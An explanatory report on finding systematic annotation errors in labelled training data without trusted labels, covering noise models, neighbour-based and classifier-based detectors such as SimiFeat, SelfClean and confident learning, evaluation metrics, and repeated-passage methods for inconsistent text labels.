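# Unsupervised detection of systematic annotation errors in training data

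## What is a systematic annotation error, and what does "unsupervised" mean here?

Most AI systems learn from annotated data, meaning texts, images or recordings that people, and increasingly other models, have labelled. A label may name the animal in a photograph, mark the company names in a news report, or record which of two chatbot answers a reader preferred. Some of these labels are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of corrupted labels in real-world datasets at 8.0 to 38.5 per cent. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) cites figures of around 2 per cent, sometimes above 5, for several well-known language datasets. Neural networks are large enough to memorise wrong labels along with the right ones, which makes them do worse on new data.

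A systematic annotation error is one whose probability depends on the item's content, so it recurs on similar items. For example, an annotator may consistently label sarcastic compliments as praise, and a model trained on those labels can learn this pattern as if it were part of the task. Mistakes made from tiredness at the end of a long shift are more scattered. Unsupervised detection means looking for systematic errors without trusted labels, which are labels from a source taken to be correct, such as an expert's check. It is appealing mostly because trusted labels are expensive. They are also scarce almost by definition, because annotation would be unnecessary if the right answer were already available for every item, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out.

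### Errors, inconsistencies and omissions

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked the names of persons, places, organisations and miscellaneous things. It has examples of most of the ways a label can go wrong. In one article, "Durban" is labelled as a person, although the sentence is about the South African city. This is an annotation error in the strict sense, because exactly one label is correct and the annotator chose another.

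An ambiguous item has more than one defensible label, so choosing either is not a mistake. In "They were visiting relatives", an example from Klie and colleagues, "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective. An inconsistency occurs when annotators give similar ambiguous items different labels. For example, a tennis report in CoNLL-2003 mentions the "Wimbledon champion" Richard Krajicek, with "Wimbledon" labeled as a place, but in the report's headline "Wimbledon" is labeled as miscellaneous. Either label is defensible, but using both is hard to defend. Klie and colleagues found inconsistencies harder to detect than plain errors.

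An omission is something that should have been annotated but wasn't. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, a corrected edition of the same corpus, noticed that the original annotators had marked time zones such as "GMT" and "EST" as names in some sentences but not in others. Once they decided that time zones count as names, every unmarked one became an omission. Their revision changed the label on 1,832 names (5.2 per cent) and added 625 mentions (1.8 per cent, including names whose boundaries they moved). In an image, an omission could be a pedestrian with no box drawn around them. Omissions need separate treatment because there is no existing label to check, so a method has to check each unmarked segment (a stretch of text or audio, or a region of an image, that can be annotated on its own) for a missing annotation.

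All these definitions assume that someone has decided what the correct label is, and researchers differ on what counts as an error. Harvey and colleagues reserve "error" for cases where an annotator did not follow the instructions. They list ambiguity (instructions too thin to settle the case), impossibility (too little information in the item), subjectivity, and annotators from the wrong population as separate categories. An annotator who faithfully applies a bad instruction therefore commits no error in their scheme, but under the definition used here the label is still an error if the task has a correct answer and the instruction misses it. The distinction does not change the labels themselves, but it matters for repair, since retraining annotators will not fix a faulty guideline. Harvey and colleagues also warn that annotators may agree with one another while all of them misread the concept,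 so agreement is not reliable evidence that labels are correct.

### What the chance of a mistake depends on

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and classify it by what affects the probability of a mistake. In the simplest model, called random error, every item has the same risk of being mislabeled. In the second, the risk depends on the item's true class. Annotators are more likely to call a dog a cat than a fish, to use an example from Song and colleagues, but every dog has the same risk of being mislabeled. In the third, the risk depends on the item itself, so a blurred photo of a dog in long grass is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp photo of one on a carpet. Only the third kind is systematic in the full sense, because class-dependent error does not vary with anything about an item beyond its class.

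A noise transition matrix describes the first two kinds completely. It is a table whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. (Some authors write the indices the other way round.) Take an invented set of 10,000 online comments, of which 1,000 are abusive and 9,000 harmless:

| True class | Labelled abusive | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.90 | 0.10 |
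| Harmless | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Annotators label 100 of the 1,000 abusive comments as harmless, an error rate of 10 per cent. They also label 180 harmless comments as abusive, so one in six of the 1,080 comments labelled abusive is mislabelled, even though the error rate for harmless comments is only 2 per cent. If the errors were purely random, these two rates, the off-diagonal entries, would be equal.

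Suppose exactly 100 of the 1,000 abusive comments were sarcastic. The 100 that the annotators missed could be a random tenth of the abusive comments, or they could be all the sarcastic ones. The matrix is the same in both cases, because it counts the errors in each class but doesn't show which comments were mislabelled. A filter trained on the first dataset has about 90 correctly labelled examples of sarcastic abuse to learn from, while a filter trained on the second has none and learns to treat sarcasm as harmless.

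Matrices from real data have the same limit. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (Wang and Mueller, 2022) compared the original CoNLL-2003 test set with a corrected version. In the original, 5.39 per cent of words that begin a miscellaneous name were not labelled as part of a name, compared with 0.49 per cent of words that begin a person's name. The risk of a missed name therefore varies by class, but these percentages don't show whether the missed names were varied or mostly of one kind.

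Modelling content-dependent error requires a separate matrix $T(x)$ for every item $x$. With $K$ classes, that means $K^2$ functions of the item instead of $K^2$ constants (*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, 2020). The noisy data do not determine those functions without further assumptions, and this problem motivates *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022). The assumptions can be demanding. For example, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) covers content-dependent noise between two classes, but only if the two flip probabilities for each item add up to less than one. The sarcastic comments break that condition because annotators flip their labels every time, which is one reason such errors can escape detection altogether.

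Much of the field therefore still uses a single matrix. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), class-dependent noise is still the standard assumption and has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from item to item. That is a reasonable defence for training a decent classifier despite the noise, but a weak one for finding out which items are wrong, because the assumption ignores the differences between items of the same class that are needed to identify the errors.

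### Sorting methods by the information they use

Klie and colleagues assume that someone has just finished annotating a dataset, that none of it has been cleaned, and that no other data with the same labelling scheme exist.

An unsupervised method can use the items alone, without their labels. A model turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items lie close together, and a program then groups neighbouring items or picks out outliers. Without the labels, this method cannot identify which ones are wrong, but it can point a reviewer to a group of items worth checking.

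Most methods use the noisy labels as well as the items. Some look for the same word with different labels in the same context. Others use a nearest-neighbour vote, which compares an item's label with the labels of the items closest to it in the embedding. Others train a classifier on nine tenths of the noisy data, compare its predictions with the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeat until every item has been held out once. This report calls all these methods unsupervised, along with those that use only the items, because none of them relies on verified labels. This is a looser definition than the usual one in machine learning, where learning from any labels is supervised.

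Two other sources of information serve as comparison: an outside model that predicts the labels itself, such as a large language model asked to relabel the items, and a set of trusted labels, usually from an expert's check of a sample. The distinction between unsupervised methods and those that use an outside model is not perfectly sharp, because the embeddings nearly always come from a model trained on other data. A method still counts as unsupervised if that model only measures similarity and does not predict the labels.

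Researchers do need trusted information to test a method, because they have to know which labels were wrong. One easy way to get it is to change correct labels on purpose. Klie and colleagues did this for three of their nine datasets, giving a random 5 per cent of the items a different label, and found these errors comparatively easy to detect. Unlike human mistakes, the injected errors did not vary with the item's actual label. High scores on injected random errors are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect systematic ones.

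### Preference pairs and reward models

Language models learn part of their behaviour from a special sort of annotation. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that the annotator preferred, and the response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

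$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, averaged over all pairs. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the label on the same pair raises the loss to 2.13, and training then pushes the scores towards the wrong answer. A few isolated swaps largely cancel out, but swaps that recur on one kind of response shift the scores for that kind.

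Errors are less clearly defined for preferences than for place names. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats each preference as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths. Two nearly equal responses should therefore each win about half the time, so a surprising label need not be a mistake. Reasonable annotators may also disagree. But annotators may sometimes reward a false answer for its confident tone, an example given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the instructions ask for the true answer, this is a systematic annotation error.

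### Measuring a detector

Some detectors flag suspect labels, while others score every label and rank the most suspicious first. For a detector that flags, precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that it flags. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. For a ranking, average precision is the mean, over all errors, of the precision among the labels from the top of the list down to each error. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct label, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

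A detector can have a high AUC even when most of the labels at the top of its list of suspects are correct. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels (2 per cent) are wrong, and a detector's ranking has an error at every fifth position until the last one at position 1,000. The AUC is 0.96 because most correct labels rank below all the errors. Yet a reviewer who reads the first 100 suspects finds 20 errors and 80 false alarms. Average precision is 0.20, and flagging the first 1,000 labels gives an F1 of 0.33. These scores are low because there are so many correct labels. The 800 false alarms are only 8 per cent of the 9,800 correct labels, but they outnumber the errors four to one. The list is still far better than random checking, which would find about 2 errors per 100 labels.

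Wang and Mueller found a milder version of this on real errors. In the CoNLL-2003 test set, 5.38 per cent of sentences contained a wrong label. Their best method ranked each sentence by the lowest probability that a trained model gave to any of its labels. With one of their models, it reached an AUC of 0.906 and an average precision (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.436. By their figures, roughly half of the 184 top-ranked sentences contained an error.

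Klie and colleagues therefore advise against AUC for this task, arguing that it heavily overestimates performance when errors are rare. Their advice is sound, but their reason for it is weak. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that rarity alone does not make average precision the better measure. AUC weighs all false alarms equally, while average precision penalises those near the top of the list more heavily, so the choice should depend on how the list will be used. Average precision suits a reviewer who has time to check only a few hundred items, while AUC is better for someone who must not miss an error and will read far down the list. McDermott and colleagues also show that average precision can favour improvements in groups where the target is common over improvements in groups where it is rare. A detector can therefore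 raise its average precision by improving on the kinds of item that annotators often get wrong, while becoming no better, or even worse, on the rest.

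## How do these methods flag a suspicious label?

The two main kinds of unsupervised method compare an item's label either with the labels of its neighbours in an embedding or with the predictions of a classifier trained on the noisy labels. Researchers have tested both mostly on images, especially CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photos, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively.

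### Voting among neighbours

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) proposed SimiFeat, which needs only an embedding and the noisy labels. For each item, SimiFeat finds the ten closest other items and counts their labels. Dividing the counts by ten gives a label distribution, a rough estimate of what the item's own label should be.

Suppose a photo is labelled "dog", and of its ten neighbours, seven are labelled "cat", two "dog" and one "fox". The label distribution is then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The voting variant, SimiFeat-V, picks the most common label, "cat", and flags the photo because its own label is different.

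The ranking variant, SimiFeat-R, gives each label a score instead of a verdict. The score is the cosine similarity between the neighbours' distribution $\hat{y}$ and a vector that has a 1 for the item's own label and a 0 everywhere else. For the photo above, this works out as

$$\text{score}(\text{dog}) = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{dog}}}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert_2} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}} = 0.27$$

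If the same photo had the label "cat", it would score 0.95. The share of neighbours with the same label would be a simpler score, but it ignores how the other neighbours are split. Suppose four of the ten neighbours are labelled "dog". If the other six are all labelled "cat", the label "dog" scores 0.55, and "cat" is more likely to be correct. If three of the six are labelled "cat" and three "fox", "dog" scores 0.69 and is still the most common label.

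SimiFeat-R then sorts all the photos labelled "dog" by score and flags the lowest. To decide how many, it estimates the share of wrong labels in each class from how often neighbours' labels agree. If the estimate is 8 per cent and there are 500 photos labelled "dog", it flags 40. Both variants repeat the procedure 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and keep the labels flagged in more than half of the rounds as the final list.

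All of this depends on the neighbours really being the same kind of thing. Zhu and colleagues write $1-\delta_k$ for the probability that an item and its $k$ nearest neighbours all belong to one true class. For a task with two classes and an error rate of at most $e$, they prove that

$$P(\text{vote is correct}) > (1-\delta_k) \cdot P(\text{most of } k+1 \text{ labels are right})$$

where the second factor treats the labels as independent draws, each wrong with probability $e$. With ten neighbours, this factor is 0.99 if a fifth of the labels are wrong and 0.75 if two fifths are. Adding neighbours raises the second factor but lowers the first, because the search reaches further out and picks up items of other classes. Zhu and colleagues settled on ten.

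The method doesn't need all of an item's neighbours to share its true class, since a vote can still be right when a few belong to other classes. With embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, all ten neighbours shared the item's true class for only 64 per cent of CIFAR-10 photos and 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 photos. SimiFeat-R still reached an F1 of 0.87 and 0.79 respectively on labels collected from crowd workers. A bad embedding does make detection worse, though. On the CIFAR-10 crowd labels, an encoder trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels gave an F1 of 0.98, and one trained on the correct CIFAR-100 labels gave 0.60.

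Independence is the more worrying assumption for systematic errors. If annotators give most of the photos in one neighbourhood the same wrong label, that label wins the vote and the method flags the few correct labels.

### Distances and clusters

*Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented SelfClean, which uses self-supervised learning to train an encoder on the images it will check, without their labels, rather than using a ready-made embedding. In the version that worked best overall, called DINO, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network when the two are given different views of the same image. Images with similar content end up close together in the resulting embedding. The approach is attractive for X-rays or photographs of skin, which look little like the everyday photos used to train most ready-made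 embeddings.

SelfClean looks for off-topic images, near-duplicates and label errors. An off-topic image is one that got into the dataset by mistake, such as a failed scan among chest X-rays, and often no label in the scheme fits it. SelfClean finds these images with agglomerative clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. Ordinary images join a large cluster early, so an image that stays alone until the last few merges is far from all the others and goes to the top of the list of suspected off-topic images. This step ignores the labels, so it cannot distinguish a failed scan from a correctly labelled scan of a rare disease, and a person has to check the images it flags.

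For label errors, SelfClean compares two distances. One is the distance $m_{=}$ from the image to the nearest image with the same label, and the other is the distance $m_{\neq}$ to the nearest image with a different label. The score is

$$s = \frac{m_{\neq}^2}{m_{=}^2 + m_{\neq}^2}$$

and a low score is suspicious. If the nearest image with the same label is at a distance of 0.3 and the nearest with another label at 0.1, the score is 0.01/0.10, or 0.10. Swapping the distances gives 0.90. Since only one image of each sort enters the formula, a single bad label nearby can do damage. A mislabelled image whose near-duplicate has the same wrong label gets a score close to 1 and looks perfectly safe.

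Gröger and colleagues tested SelfClean by randomly changing 5 per cent of the labels in three datasets. With its own DINO encoder, it reached an average precision of 0.54 on everyday photos, 0.88 on X-rays and 0.14 on skin disease images. Confident learning, a method from the other family explained below, reached 0.42, 0.79 and 0.11. On errors people had already found in two real datasets, SelfClean scored 0.48 on Food-101N, a collection of food photos from the web, against 0.31 for the next best method. On the validation images of ImageNet, a very large photo collection, it scored 0.084 against 0.043, but a reviewer working down the ImageNet list would still find mostly false alarms.

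The choice of encoder mattered as much as the choice of formula. Gröger and colleagues mixed several kinds of fault into STL-10, a set of everyday photos, and compared two encoders. The one trained without labels on STL-10 itself was far better at finding off-topic images than the one trained on labelled ImageNet photos, with an average precision of 0.27 against 0.02. The ImageNet encoder was better at finding label errors, with 0.63 against 0.25. They suggest that ImageNet's images and labels resemble those of STL-10. If so, the ImageNet encoder had already learned from ImageNet's labels which photos belong together. That is a substantial help to a method meant to work without trusted labels, and it may not be available for a new kind of medical image.

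### Where neighbour comparison breaks down

Most tests of these detectors use datasets in which a fifth or more of the labels are wrong. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, June 2026) tests SimiFeat-R at much lower error rates and on a harder kind of annotation, boxes drawn around objects. It compares five embedding models: ResNet-34 (an older image network), two sizes of CLIP, DINO, and DINO's successor, DINOv2.

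The first tests used CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 40 per cent of the labels changed. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any other at random. Asymmetric noise always replaces it with the next class on the list, so all the errors in a class have the same wrong label. With symmetric noise, F1 rose steadily with the error rate, and ResNet-34 reached 0.91 at 40 per cent. With asymmetric noise, the scores rose at first and then fell at the higher rates, because the same wrong label appeared several times in one neighbourhood. At 30 per cent, ResNet-34 scored 0.81, close to the 0.84 that Zhu and colleagues had reported.

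At low error rates all five models did badly. The method overestimated how many labels were wrong, so it kept flagging labels after it had run out of real errors. Sieberichs and colleagues tested it on VOC2012, a set of photos with boxes around objects of 20 classes. They took a version that others had already cleaned, cut out each of the 43,294 boxes, and treated every cut-out as a separate image. Before they added any errors, the method flagged between 1,794 boxes (with DINOv2) and 4,671 (with ResNet-34), or 4 to 11 per cent of the total. They checked every flagged box by hand and found 63 real errors across all five models. For any single model, only 1 to 2 per cent of the flags were right. Around three in five of the flagged boxes had correct labels but held objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the photo.

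With this many false alarms, even a model that found every error would have an F1 of only about 0.33 if 1 per cent of the boxes had a wrong label. The method scores much better at 40 per cent noise partly because there are many more errors to find.

Sieberichs and colleagues then removed the 63 errors and added their own. With 40 per cent symmetric noise, the CLIP and DINO models reached an F1 of about 0.95, and ResNet-34 was consistently worse. With asymmetric noise, the scores peaked when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and then dropped to about 0.6 for every model. Nearly half of the boxes in VOC2012 contain people, and the asymmetric noise changed "person" labels to the next class on the list, "potted plant". At a rate of 40 per cent, some 7,700 people were labelled as potted plants, far outnumbering the real ones. Most "potted plant" labels were now wrong and most "person" labels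 were right, but the method estimated similar error rates for the two classes and so flagged many correctly labelled people. This failure can also occur in other datasets, since real datasets often have one dominant class.

Misplaced boxes were harder to find than wrong labels. Sieberichs and colleagues created them by moving the corners of a box until its overlap with the original, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, fell to a set value. Even when they had shifted 40 per cent of the boxes to an overlap of 0.4, many went undetected. Detection improved when the shift was larger. The models also ranked differently than they had on labels. ResNet-34 did well on misplaced boxes, while DINOv2, which had raised the fewest false alarms on labels, did worst. An embedding that barely changes when half of a dog is missing is useless for detecting a misplaced box, even though that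 stability helps it recognise the dog. If an object has no box at all, these methods cannot flag the error because there is no cut-out to compare.

The researchers also tested the method on real annotation errors in KITTI, a set of 7,481 street scenes for research on self-driving cars. As far as they knew, its 51,853 boxes had never been systematically checked. Depending on the embedding, the method flagged between 2,491 and 5,062 boxes, of which 19 to 26 per cent were faulty. Together the five embedding models found 1,722 faulty boxes: 1,195 with a wrong label, 197 in the wrong place and 330 with some other defect, often a box around an object that was completely hidden from view. The best single model found only 655 of the 1,195 wrong labels, so a second embedding is worth the small extra effort.

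The best model found 655 of the 1,195 wrong labels, and 589 of those were boxes labelled "Don't Care", which KITTI uses for regions with unlabelled or ambiguous objects. Some of these regions contain a recognisable car. Whether the label is an error depends on how the instructions distinguish a car from a region to ignore. Outside this category, the five models together found only about 100 wrong labels. The result is therefore more useful for revising KITTI's instructions than for counting annotators' mistakes. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the boxes that the method did not flag.

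What the method has going for it is speed. Processing all of VOC2012 took between 5 minutes with ResNet-34 and 16 minutes with DINOv2.

### Disagreement with a trained model

The other family starts from a classifier trained on the noisy labels. In the simplest version, retagging, the classifier labels every item again and the method flags each item whose new label differs from the old one. This only works if the classifier has not seen the item's label during training. In a preliminary paper, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image models for 40 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels wrong. By the end, the models reproduced at least 99 per cent of the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels revealed at most 1 per cent of them.

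Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, so each item's prediction comes from a classifier that wasn't trained on that item's label.

Another weakness of retagging is that classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others. A model trained on mostly harmless comments will lean towards "harmless", so retagging will flag correct "abusive" labels and overlook abusive comments labelled harmless. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) corrects for this by using the same held-out predictions but comparing each probability with a threshold for its class. The threshold $t_j$ for class $j$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to $j$ over all the items labelled $j$. An item counts as a likely member of $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it is counted only in the most probable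 one, and if it reaches none, it is not counted.

Here are ten invented comments, four labelled abusive and six labelled harmless:

| Comment | Label | P(abusive) | P(harmless) | Retagging | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abusive | 0.70 | 0.30 | keep | counts as abusive |
| 2 | abusive | 0.60 | 0.40 | keep | counts as abusive |
| 3 | abusive | 0.48 | 0.52 | **flag** | counts as abusive |
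| 4 | abusive | 0.06 | 0.94 | **flag** | counts as harmless: **flag** |
| 5 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | keep | counts as harmless |
| 6 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | keep | counts as harmless |
| 7 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 | keep | counts as harmless |
| 8 | harmless | 0.12 | 0.88 | keep | counts as harmless |
| 9 | harmless | 0.48 | 0.52 | keep | counts as abusive: **flag** |
| 10 | harmless | 0.30 | 0.70 | keep | not counted |

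The threshold for "abusive" is the average of 0.70, 0.60, 0.48 and 0.06, which is 0.46. The threshold for "harmless" is 0.82. Comments 3 and 9 both have a probability of 0.48 for "abusive" and 0.52 for "harmless", but comment 3 is labeled "abusive" and comment 9 is labeled "harmless". Retagging flags comment 3 because "harmless" is the more probable label. Confident learning flags comment 9 instead, because 0.48 is above the threshold for "abusive" and 0.52 is well below the threshold for "harmless".

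The next step is a count matrix, with the given labels in the rows and the likely true classes in the columns:

| | Likely abusive | Likely harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled abusive | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled harmless | 1 | 4 |

Comment 10 is missing from the second row, so confident learning scales that row up from five comments to six, which gives 1.2 and 4.8. It then estimates that 1 + 1.2, or 2.2, of the ten labels are wrong. The columns also give an estimate of the noise transition matrix. About 4.2 comments are truly abusive, and 1.2 of them are labelled "harmless", so an abusive comment has an estimated 29 per cent chance of being mislabelled.

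The last step is pruning, which means choosing which items to remove or send to a reviewer. One option is to take the flagged comments directly. Another, prune by class, uses the estimated number of errors in each row and removes that many items, choosing those with the lowest probability for their given label. A third, prune by noise rate, goes cell by cell and removes the items whose probability for the rival class exceeds that for the given label by the most. All three pick comments 4 and 9 in this small table, but their lists differ on large datasets with many classes.

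Northcutt and colleagues assume that the risk of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and prove that the method then finds every error if two conditions hold. Each label must be more common among items that truly belong to its class than among items of any other class, and the classifier's probabilities must fall on the correct side of the thresholds. The sarcastic comments from the earlier example meet the first condition but not the second, because the classifier confidently predicts "harmless" for them. The method therefore counts their labels as correct.

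Results in practice can fall well short of the theorem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a human review of 40,000 test pages from a collection of scanned documents. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent of the pages. Confident learning estimated 2.0 to 6.0 per cent, depending on the classifier, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Plain retagging found more of the bad labels, between 23.5 and 38.4 per cent, but about half or more of its flags were false alarms.

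A method can accurately estimate how many labels are wrong and still misidentify which ones. Li and colleagues ran confident learning on Food-101N, where 19.2 per cent of the labels they audited were wrong. It flagged 19.8 per cent, but only 46 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. The totals nearly matched because the number of correct labels it flagged was close to the number of wrong labels it missed.

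### Following labels through training

Cross-validation requires training several extra models, but methods based on training dynamics need only one. A neural network usually learns the regular patterns in its data first and memorises the exceptions later, so it tends to fit wrong labels late in training. These methods therefore flag the labels that the network is slow to fit.

Data maps, also called dataset cartography, record the probability that the network gives to an item's label after each epoch and take the average. Suppose a correctly labelled photo gets 0.55, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 over five epochs, and a mislabelled one gets 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.90. Their final probabilities are nearly equal, but their averages are 0.83 and 0.38.

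The area under the margin does the same with logits, the raw scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. For an item with the label $\tilde{y}$ and logits $z^{[t]}$ at epoch $t$, it is

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E}\Big(z^{[t]}_{\tilde{y}} - \max_{k \neq \tilde{y}} z^{[t]}_{k}\Big)$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs. If a photo labelled "dog" has a logit of 1.5 for "dog" and 4.0 for "cat", its margin at that epoch is −2.5. A low average means that some other class was ahead for much of the training.

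Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, split methods of this kind into interchangeable parts and tested the combinations on image and tabular data. They let each method flag as many items as there were wrong labels and counted the errors it missed. No method was best in every test. The most reliable was a new combination of the two just described, which averages the probabilities over all epochs and then measures how far the given label's probability exceeds that of the most probable alternative. They also found that using predictions on held-out data did not consistently help. For most methods other than confident learning, a single model trained on all the data worked better, provided the method used the model's whole training history and not just the final epoch.

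The weak point is the assumption that a label learned late is wrong. Zhu and colleagues observe that rare but correct items may be harder for a network to memorise than common wrong ones. Systematic errors can be common, and the network can learn them early along with the regular patterns.

### How the two families compare

In older comparisons, the neighbour-based method did better. Zhu and colleagues originally tested SimiFeat-R on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10, about 16 per cent of them wrong, and for CIFAR-100, about 40 per cent wrong. It reached an F1 of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on CIFAR-100, while confident learning reached 0.56 and 0.65. They also tested artificial errors that were more likely on some images than others, depending on their content, which is closer to systematic error than random flips are. With 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong in this way, SimiFeat-R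 scored 0.82 and confident learning 0.63. Part of the lead on CIFAR-10 came from the embedding. When both methods used the same CLIP embedding, the gap on the crowd workers' labels shrank from 27 points to 18. CORES, another method that trains on the noisy labels, beat SimiFeat in some of the original tests but found almost no errors in others, which suggests that a method's average score is a poor predictor of its performance on a particular dataset.

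Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how neighbour methods compare with others is limited. Pickler and colleagues left out neighbour methods because these rely on outside models, and Sieberichs and colleagues tested only a neighbour method. Li and colleagues compared a neighbour vote with confident learning on the same images, but they took the neighbours from the embedding of the model trained on the noisy labels. They did not test SimiFeat, which uses a separate encoder, and they were promoting their own method.

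Their results show why the separate encoder matters. After two epochs of training, the neighbour vote estimated that 9.0 per cent of the labels in a mildly noisy version of CIFAR-10 were wrong, close to the true figure of 8.3. After 40 epochs, its estimate was 0.9 per cent. By then the model had moved the mislabelled photos towards the classes on their labels, so the labels of their new neighbours matched those labels. Confident learning, with its held-out predictions, flagged 5.8 per cent. At very high error rates, the vote flagged too many labels even early in training. With 58 per cent of the labels wrong at random, it flagged 85 per cent, because most of the labels around a correctly labelled photo differed from its own.

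The methods differ in how much computation they need. A neighbour method with a ready-made embedding needs one pass over the data and a search for neighbours, which takes minutes for tens of thousands of images. SelfClean also needs to train an encoder. Confident learning took Li and colleagues four extra training runs, or about 23 minutes on a graphics processor for an image set of ordinary size, and larger models take longer. Training dynamics add almost no computation if a model is being trained anyway and its predictions are saved after each epoch.

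The training-based methods take more computing, but they don't need an embedding that already separates the classes, which helps when the difference between two classes is subtle or specific to the task. However, the classifier learns from labels that are partly wrong, so it can learn the errors too. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites evidence that the performance of even strong pipelines built on confident learning varies considerably with the dataset and the type of noise, and proposes choosing the mix of detectors to suit each dataset.

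Confident learning is less accurate when errors share a direction. Li and colleagues changed 40 per cent of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to that of one similar class. Confident learning's AUC was 0.69, and just over half of its flags were right. When they scattered the errors at random over all the classes, its AUC was 0.99 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong and still 0.97 with 60 per cent wrong. Their own method compares the changes that a label would make to the network with the changes typical of each class, and its AUC was 0.94 on the errors that shared a direction. Even in that test, the errors fell at random within each class, so every neighbourhood still contained some correct labels.

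## How well do they find inconsistent labelling?

One early method finds inconsistent labels by searching for repeated passages and comparing their labels, since the same words in the same context should normally be labelled the same way. It needs no embedding or classifier. *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation* (Dickinson and Meurers, 2003) tried this on the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank, where every word has a tag such as noun, adjective or past-tense verb. An automatic tagger had assigned the tags, and people had then corrected them.

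### Repeated passages

A variation n-gram is a run of n words that occurs more than once, with a different label on at least one of the words. The program starts with every single word that has more than one label somewhere in the corpus. It extends each one by a word to the left or right, keeps the longer runs that recur with different labels, and repeats this until no runs are left. The search is fast enough for a large corpus because every variation 10-gram contains a variation 9-gram, so the program can ignore the rest of the text. The longest run it found had 224 words and occurred twice, with different labels on ten of the words.

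The same word can correctly have different tags, as when "can" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in another. Dickinson and Meurers used two rules of thumb to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. A difference in tags is more likely to be a mistake when the identical passage containing the word is longer, and it is a less reliable sign of a mistake when the word is at the start or end of the passage than when it is in the middle. For example, "joined" was the first word of an identical 37-word passage and had two tags. Both were right, because "has" came before it in only one of the two places.

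Among repeated runs of six words or more, the program found 2,495 places where the tags differed. Dickinson and Meurers checked them all by hand, and 2,436 (98 per cent) involved a real error. Of the other 59, 57 were at the edge of a run. Few methods in this field come close to that precision. But it applies only to passages that recur word for word, and nobody knows how many errors the rest of the corpus contained.

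### Counting the labels of a word

Most text doesn't repeat itself that exactly. Hollenstein, Schneider and Webber (2016), in *Inconsistency Detection in Semantic Annotation*, proposed two scores that ignore the context and only count how often each word or phrase has each label. Label entropy measures how evenly the labels are split. If a share $p_j$ of the occurrences has the label $j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

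which is 0 if all the labels agree and 1 if two labels are equally common. Weighted discrepancy is based on the difference between the counts of the most and the least frequent label. The table applies both ideas to counts that Dickinson and Meurers give for the Wall Street Journal, with the difference before any weighting:

| Word | Labels | Entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "centennial", in one repeated sentence | 10 noun, 4 adjective | 0.86 | 6 |
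| "Brothers", in "Salomon Brothers" | 42 singular name, 30 plural name | 0.98 | 12 |
| "Motors", in "General Motors" | 51 plural name, 35 singular name | 0.97 | 16 |
| "the", anywhere | 56,300 determiner, 17 other | 0.004 | 56,283 |

Ranking by entropy puts the evenly split words first and "the" last. Ranking by the difference instead puts "the" first, which is useful if the 17 odd labels are errors.

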